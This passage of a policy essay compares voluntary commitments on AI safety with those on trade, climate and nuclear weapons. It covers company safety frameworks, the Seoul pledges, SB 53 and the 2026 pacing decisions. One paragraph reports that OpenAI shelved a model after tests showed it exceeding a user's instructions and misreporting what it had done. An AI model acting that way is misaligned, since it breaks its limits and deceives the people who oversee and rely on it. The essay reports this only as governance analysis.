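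Rules that constrain developers are a better test. South Korea's parliament passed a framework law on AI in December 2024, seven months after the country hosted the Seoul summit. The law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The summit may have helped, though lawmakers had been working on AI bills for years. The EU's AI Act has stricter duties for the most capable models, which began to apply in August 2025. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, long before the Bletchley summit. Britain's governing party promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill.

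The United States reversed course most sharply. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A few weeks later his administration refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and that June it renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of this broke the Bletchley Declaration, which lets each country choose its own policies, and the other signers had no agreed procedure for asking the United States to explain the changes. APEC's trade reviews would at least have required an American official to answer questions.

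CAISI still tested models, including Chinese ones, and worked with its British counterpart on Kimi K3 in July 2026. The British institute had also been renamed, replacing "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and it kept testing too. Joint testing continued through a change of president, two name changes and a refusal to sign a declaration. This is good evidence that a shared measurement method can last without legal obligation, and it suggests that the declarations did little to sustain it.

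Britain then moved back towards international declarations. It had refused to sign the declaration in Paris in 2025, but it joined the Paris Call in November 2026. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it promised closer cooperation on AI security and international governance with Norway, another signer of the Paris Call.

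Some of the firmest American rules came from California, which had signed none of the declarations. In September 2025 the state passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Most of the companies concerned were based in California, and the state did not need another government to act first.

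## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

Governments that promise safeguards for dangerous frontier AI models depend on a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to build them. Most of these companies have published safety policies. These resemble APEC's Individual Action Plans more closely than anything governments have written on AI, because each company writes its own policy, sets its own pace and can revise the text when it likes. The companies' record of keeping these policies is therefore the closest thing to a trial of APEC's method on AI safety.

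### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research the risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues.

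The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could read it as exempting weaker models. The September text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Neither text assigned anyone to check compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if a company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. That is less agreement than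 it sounds, because they awarded about half the points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple scored 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, part of their high score reflects the problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about, in which parties comply because they promised roughly what they were going to do anyway. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising.

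Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent, 11 of the 16 companies got nothing, and none got full marks. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34 percent and half the companies got nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US safety institute test their models. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of those points by default.

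These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and they had good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves. A company could score zero for weight security because it had neglected security or because it had kept its protections private. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each described some of their protections, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

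The scoring was also generous in places, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises. The researchers wanted signers to publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to answer that question.

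### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signers included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

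This promise was better than any that governments made at the summits, because it had a date, a required document and a commitment to stop. It also let each company choose its own thresholds.

About a dozen of the 20 signers published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after. They included most of the leading developers, though several published only in the last week before the summit. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu did not publish one in time. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and missed that deadline too. It completed the framework in August 2025, a few weeks after agreeing to the safety chapter of a European code, so the prospect of regulation may have influenced it more than its promise did.

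Publishing a framework is the easy part of keeping these promises. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Few companies had said at what level of ability they would stop development, although the Seoul text required something close to that. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade companies' safety practices more broadly. In December 2025 the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI shared. In 2026 Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to nuclear-style inspection, and rated companies' voluntary commitments the weakest design, though they are what governs the most capable models. One analyst made those ratings, and the institute's grades also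 rest on judgement, but no outside grader has rated the companies' efforts highly.

Companies have sometimes failed at simpler things, such as publishing a safety report when they release a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without one, and published a short report some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google disagreed, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

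Chinese companies mostly made their promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and be open about what their models can do. These commitments are close to the White House list but lack the Seoul requirement that a company name a point at which it would stop. The Future of Life Institute gave every Chinese company it graded in December 2025 a D or D-, about the same as xAI and Meta, so careful and careless companies do not divide neatly by country. Z.ai matters most here because it signed at Seoul and its GLM-5.3 was the strongest publicly downloadable model for hacking in October 2026.

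### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals do not match them. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had a similar provision in a footnote to its policy. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

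Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it adopted a new version that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises a unilateral pause in all such cases. Instead, the company publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer.

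There are reasonable arguments for such clauses. A promise to keep losing customers indefinitely to a careless rival is hard to believe, and a company that admits this is at least being honest. If a rival has already published a model that helps people build a virus, a company's filter on its own model protects fewer people. Conditional promises are also the kind that work in an assurance game, where each side wants safeguards as long as the other has them.

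But these clauses are only half of that promise, because they let a company lower its safeguards when a rival behaves badly without committing it to raise them when a rival behaves well. The company also decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has an interest in the answer. The Information Technology Agreement handled the same worry much better, since its tariff cuts started only when countries with 90 percent of the trade had joined, and anyone could check the figure. As written, the clauses probably weaken the promises more than they make them credible. The reverse would be true if an outside tester judged the rivals' safeguards and the clauses worked in both directions.

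### Restraint by one company in autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Within five months, two of the leading companies had held something back despite this pressure.

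OpenAI went first, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, over concerns its researchers raised during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to multiple reports cited in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

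This counts in favour of the voluntary method, since a company set a standard, failed to meet it and accepted the loss. But it is a fairly easy case, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The company also kept its research and gave up only a release. By 1 December UK AISI had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

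Anthropic's decision is a harder test because it concerned training. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The announcement was widely covered, including in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

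Anthropic promised in July 2023 to protect its model weights, and Wang and colleagues scored it among the three best companies on that promise. More than three years later, its chief executive thought the protection was not good enough for the next generation of models. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since stronger models need stronger security, but a good score on disclosure is little guarantee that security will stay adequate.

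Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thought the figure slightly too low.

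The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff keep finding better methods with the models they have, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they learned in December. The company loses the help the new model would have given them. If that model would make research 6 percent faster, to use an invented figure, six weeks without it would set research back about two and a half days.

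In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assess an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on how well pretrained models may predict text. They argue that if research continues under such a limit, unused discoveries accumulate, and a company that later breaks the limit can catch up very quickly. They also think developers could plausibly build an AI as good as the best human researchers from today's pretrained models by improving post-training alone. They still favour the limit because even a temporary slowdown would provide more time.

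Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic a good deal of sales and reputation to its closest rivals while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model, as one would expect when only one company limits its development. The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. If its weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay had a benefit that a forecast of capabilities does not measure.

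After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader questioned whether the delay was real, asking if Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would expose a fake delay. Outsiders had no direct way to check, but Anthropic has given some independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and they may eventually be able to say whether the delay was real.

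Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that imposes a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. Lifland's group estimated the effect of both waits, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to make separate estimates. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. All the estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

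| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because each wait slows work on the next AI model. It is still modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model while they wait, and that model is only slightly worse. These estimates are medians from one quantitative model with wide uncertainty, and agreement between two groups that both use it is not independent confirmation.

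In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. Lifland was less critical and thought the experiment useful, partly as practice. The wait Anthropic adopted alone is between a sixth and a quarter of the one its chief executive thinks everyone should have to observe. That ratio is the most interesting number for the question of voluntary standards because it roughly measures how much a willing company weakens its commitment when it cannot count on its rivals.

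In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests how other companies might come to follow Anthropic's example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few recruits. This is peer pressure with a financial incentive, because companies compete for staff, and APEC never had anything like it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set its example, which pushes rivals to race too. He also thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, and points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place.

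Amodei concluded that setting an example would not be enough. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. By November he was asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, though he still rejected a pause. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

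### When promises became law

Some of the promises have already become law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, to accompany duties in the EU's AI Act that took effect that August. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, but following the code gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Those that refuse have to show it some other way.

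The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter includes much of what companies promised at Seoul. Signers write a safety framework, say what level of risk they will accept, assess each model against it before release, and report serious incidents. Unlike the Seoul promises, the code also requires them to send the framework and the assessments to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

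OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign. But Meta and any Chinese company that sells a covered model in Europe have the same legal duties under the Act as the signers, whereas the Seoul commitments placed no duties on companies that did not join them.

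California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is simpler. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers.

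SB 53 closely resembles an APEC Individual Action Plan, with a penalty added. Each company still writes its own commitments and the state sets no minimum safeguard, but breaking a commitment is now illegal. A developer can no longer quietly drop a safeguard the way APEC members could drop a tariff plan. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or more vaguely.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied it, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model can also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and could rewrite it. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the law, so the Midas Project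 could not sue.

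## Self-set commitments on climate and nuclear weapons

Most of what governments have promised on trade and AI has either demanded little of them or benefited them at home. Restraint on climate and nuclear weapons is harder. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays for the cuts itself while the whole world shares the benefit, and a government that gives up weapons may expose itself to a rival that keeps them. If self-set commitments change behaviour even here, the first premise in the case for the voluntary method is stronger than the tariff record suggests.

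### Binding procedure and voluntary targets

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 is a treaty, but no party has a legal duty to reach the emissions target it sets for itself. The legal duties are mostly procedural (Bodansky 2021, *Paris Agreement*). Each party must file a pledge (officially a "nationally determined contribution") every five years, take measures at home that aim to achieve it, and report its emissions and progress every two years. Experts check the reports and other governments discuss them. Every five years the parties assess their collective progress, and each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

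The agreement's compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a government files no pledge, but not because a pledge is weak or a target is missed.

Negotiators first tried binding targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 countries accepted legally binding emissions cuts that averaged 5 percent, according to Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*. The first targets, for 2008 to 2012, did not apply to developing countries, including China, and the United States never ratified the protocol. When the parties began to negotiate a second round in 2005, it quickly became clear that few countries would accept one. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments instead tried a political accord without legal force, but some of their pledges were too vague to understand.

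The Paris design was a compromise between these two failures. Falkner (2016) argues in *The Paris Agreement* that the agreement removed a major barrier to cooperation by recognising that nobody can force the major powers into drastic cuts. The US Senate was also unlikely to ratify any new climate treaty, which *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* gives as one reason negotiators settled on pledge and review. More than 180 states had submitted pledges by the start of the Paris conference, so the compromise did at least bring in nearly every state.

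### Whether the pledges grew stronger

The filing deadline is the easiest duty to check, and only 13 of the 195 parties filed their latest round of pledges by the due date of 10 February 2025 (Dunne, 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). The late governments represented 83 percent of global emissions. EU officials said their procedures made the date "basically impossible", and Indian officials said they were in "no hurry". Only five parties had met the previous deadline, in February 2020.

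Most governments did file eventually. The count was 113 by 9 November 2025, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025), and 163 a year later, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate talks in Turkey.

The compliance committee has been lenient with parties that missed the deadline for new climate plans. In July 2026, 45 parties still had no new plan and 12 had ignored repeated questions about why, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). The committee could not agree on whether to name the 12 publicly. Yamazawa's phrase "no name, no shame" describes this well, although here the governments were breaking a legal duty.

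The contents of the pledges are a more important test. In October 2026 the UN climate secretariat calculated that the plans of 154 countries would cut global emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if poorer countries met the targets that depend on outside help. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) compares this with the cuts from 2019 levels that scientists think necessary, about 37 percent to stay below 2°C and 60 percent for 1.5°C.

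A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report published six days earlier estimated that the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035 if governments carried them out in full, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The two estimates differ partly because UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019.

The emissions gap is UNEP's term for the difference between what governments have pledged and what the climate goals require. For 2035, the gap is 6 billion tonnes a year for staying below 2°C, about a tenth of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025. It is 16 billion tonnes for the most ambitious path UNEP still thinks possible, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP redefined this path because the old one assumed that serious cuts began in 2020. Against the old path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes,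 according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if governments keep every pledge and 2.8°C if they only continue with current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The 0.2°C difference is a rough measure of the pledges' depth, meaning how far they go beyond what governments are already doing. It may understate the effect of the Paris Agreement, because some current policies began as earlier pledges.

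The latest round barely strengthened the pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection of warming if countries keep their pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. After the round closed, the independent Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) left its projection for the 2030 and 2035 targets at 2.6°C. In its assessment, collective action has stalled for five years, with progress in some countries offsetting retreat in others.

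The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, as any party can with a year's notice. UNEP attributes about 0.1°C of extra warming by 2100 to the change in American policy, and Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the US targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. The estimates are not independent, because UNEP used the tracker's data. They also leave out any effect on other governments' ambition, which could be larger. Most other governments kept filing pledges. China announced its first target for an absolute cut, a modest 7 to 10 percent below its peak by 2035, even though the United States was leaving.

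### What review did in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, but researchers can compare small groups of people with and without a review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students at a German university play a game for real money in groups of five.

Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each of the five group members 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, down to zero at 100.

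The black chips represent cheap emissions cuts and the red chips expensive ones. A group has only 25 black chips, so it cannot avoid catastrophe with cheap cuts alone. Once the pool has passed 50 chips, giving a red chip costs a student €1 and returns 45 cents to them, 5 cents directly and 40 cents because the chance of losing €20 falls by two percentage points. The whole group gains €2.25. A student who cares only about money therefore keeps the chip. If everyone does this, each goes home with €14.50 instead of the €24 they would have received under full cooperation.

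The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. Each student then made a non-binding pledge of chips and contributed in two stages, and everyone could see the others' choices. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages, or after all the contributions, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

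Review made the students more ambitious. Their proposed targets averaged about 79 chips without a review and about 92 with a review after the pledges or at the end, and their pledges rose too. But in two of the three versions with a review, contributions were not significantly higher than without one. When the review came last, they were 19 percent higher, which cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84 percent to 62 percent. That result was of borderline statistical significance, and with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students reviewed at the end had already made all their contributions when the grades came out, so any effect must have come from knowing that the others would judge them.

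Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not reliably give a lot. The eleven most successful groups had almost no free riders in the first stage. The six that failed outright averaged 1.66 free riders among their five members, and the other members cut their own contributions in response. In the final review, students graded themselves more generously than their peers did, with averages of 2.4 and 3.6 on a scale where lower is better. Governments will probably also be generous when they assess their own AI policies.

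A short game among students is limited evidence about governments that deal with one another for decades. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real cooperation is harder in some ways, because there are far more than five countries and governments state their pledges in different units, which makes it difficult to see whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. In another laboratory game, inspired by a formal model of Paris-style bargaining, pledge and review did raise efficiency, apparently because it let cautious players test whether the others would cooperate before risking anything. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review does harm, and they recommend adding other measures to it, such as agreements on single gases like the one then being negotiated under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

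### The slow effects of a pledge

Defenders of the Paris Agreement can reply that pledges work in ways that neither the experiment nor the emissions gap shows. Ministers, campaigners, investors and judges at home can use a pledge to hold their government to account. Pledges also lead manufacturers to expect more demand for clean technology, so they build more of it and it gets cheaper. Cutting emissions may therefore be profitable by the time a government has to do it, even if it was costly when the government made its pledge.

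There is some evidence that self-set climate commitments under the Paris Agreement have helped. The negotiators at COP31 wrote in their draft that expected warming had fallen to around 2.6°C, from more than 4°C on some projections made before the agreement. Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean electricity met all of the growth in global demand in 2025.

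The Paris Agreement is responsible for only part of the progress. Germany began to subsidise solar power heavily in 2000, and Chinese factories were driving down the price of panels years before the conference. The negotiators also had reason to choose a baseline that would make later progress look larger.

Domestic courts provide more direct evidence. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The ruling relied partly on the Paris temperature goal, and so made an internationally unenforceable goal enforceable in Germany. Within weeks the government raised its 2030 target from a 55 percent cut below 1990 levels to a 65 percent cut.

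In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence and file progressively stronger pledges, according to the American Society of International Law. The court held that governments have limited discretion over the content of their pledges, rejecting some governments' argument that it was entirely up to them, as the legal site Just Security explains. The opinion is not binding, and it came ten years after the agreement.

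The same process could work for AI safeguards. If governments promised to require them, developers might invest in making them cheaper, and courts might enforce the promises. But ten years after the Paris Agreement, governments are still far from their goal, and AI safeguards are probably needed sooner than that.

### Weapons withdrawn by announcement

The best example of states giving up something valuable without a treaty comes from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and more than 20,000 tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. They included artillery shells, mines, depth charges and warheads for short-range missiles. That August, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who would control these weapons if the country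 broke up. The first START treaty, signed in July after nine years of negotiations, covered only long-range weapons. President George H.W. Bush did not want to wait for another treaty.

1. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for Lance missiles. It would also take tactical weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft "under normal circumstances". He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but did not wait for an answer.

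2. On 5 October Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would remove tactical weapons from ships, submarines and naval aircraft, and put warheads for air defence missiles into central storage. He also stopped nuclear tests for a year.

3. On 29 January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, confirmed these promises and added to them. Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air defence warheads and half of its tactical air force weapons.

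These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. By early May 1992 Russia had brought back the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov estimated that the Soviet and Russian promises covered more than 13,000 weapons. The initiatives were close to concerted unilateralism, except that the presidents agreed on no shared end date and set up no reviews or inspections.

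Several conditions made it possible. The Soviet Union was collapsing and could not afford to look after all its weapons, many of which would soon have needed replacing. The United States no longer had much use for its own. With Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact gone, short-range missiles fired from western Germany would have landed on friendly countries, and the US Navy found that nuclear weapons took up space and complicated visits to foreign ports. Both governments also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so hiding a few hundred artillery shells would not have given either a decisive advantage.

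Bush moved first, and others could see part of what he did. Host governments knew when American weapons left their bases, and Ukraine and Belarus knew when Soviet weapons left theirs. Congress also voted money that autumn to help the Soviet republics move and dismantle their warheads safely.

The tactical weapons were not inspected, but the United States and the Soviet Union already knew something of each other's arsenals from inspections under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States had set up an agency for those inspections in 1988 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Some caution was still justified, because the Soviet Union had been secretly developing biological weapons in breach of a treaty that provided for no inspections.

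### Doubts about Russia's part

The United States took apart its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Nobody outside Russia knows whether Russia finished the reductions it had promised. Its foreign minister told other governments in 2000 that the work was nearly complete, but in 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not met all its commitments on land-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these were goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2020 the US State Department still reported that Russia had not kept all its promises.

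Russian officials say they cut the country's tactical arsenal by about three quarters. Outside researchers estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of these weapons left and the United States about 200. Both the estimates and the official claims suggest very large cuts, even if Russia kept some weapons it had promised to destroy. No one knows how many weapons Russia would have scrapped anyway for lack of money.

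The initiatives weakened as US-Russian relations soured, and neither government had to withdraw from a treaty to depart from them. Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that Russia had moved the first tactical warheads to Belarus, which had hosted none since 1992. The US Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, due by 2034, which would undo one of Bush's cuts.

### Thirty years without American or Russian tests

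Governments have also used parallel announcements to stop nuclear tests, with mixed results. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb two months later. In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his scientists to prepare a new series of tests. Starting on 1 September, the Soviet Union set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready for a major series in the atmosphere until the following April. President Kennedy said Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

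In August 1985 Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests. President Reagan declined to stop American tests, so the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

The moratoria of the 1990s have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union's last test was in October 1990 and America's in September 1992, after which Congress imposed a pause that President Clinton extended. When China tested in October 1993, Clinton kept the American pause in place. France ended its pause in 1995 and planned up to eight tests in the Pacific, but stopped after six amid worldwide protests and boycotts. China stopped in July 1996, once it had finished its series. That September governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has never entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine of the countries it requires, including the United States, China, and Russia, which ratified it but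 later withdrew its ratification.

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria. Since then only North Korea has announced any tests, six between 2006 and 2017. This is a considerable success for voluntary restraint, and it has helped that others can detect a violation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but its organisation already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, which detected North Korea's first test even though it was smaller than a kiloton.

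The most experienced testers also gave up fairly little by stopping. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could check its weapons with computer models, so a general halt preserved its lead. Its main interest was in keeping other countries from testing, and Russia's was much the same. This makes the moratorium an assurance game, in which each side refrains from testing as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Putin said in 2023 that Russia would test only if the United States did.

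That trust is now weaker. On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the plans did not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told officials to draft proposals for possible preparations of their own. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, though it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. None of the three countries had announced a test by then, so the moratoria were holding.

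### How far the conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear restraint in the early 1990s | United States and China on AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few governments matter | Yes, mainly two | Yes, these two have most of the computing power |
| One side can no longer afford to compete | Yes, the Soviet Union | No, both are investing heavily |
| Both want to be rid of what they give up | Yes, for battlefield weapons | Only for some uses, such as AI control of nuclear launches |
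| Others can see the first moves | Mostly, as weapons left ships and bases | For releases, but hardly for training |
| Secret cheating gains little | Yes, both kept large long-range arsenals | Probably not for training |
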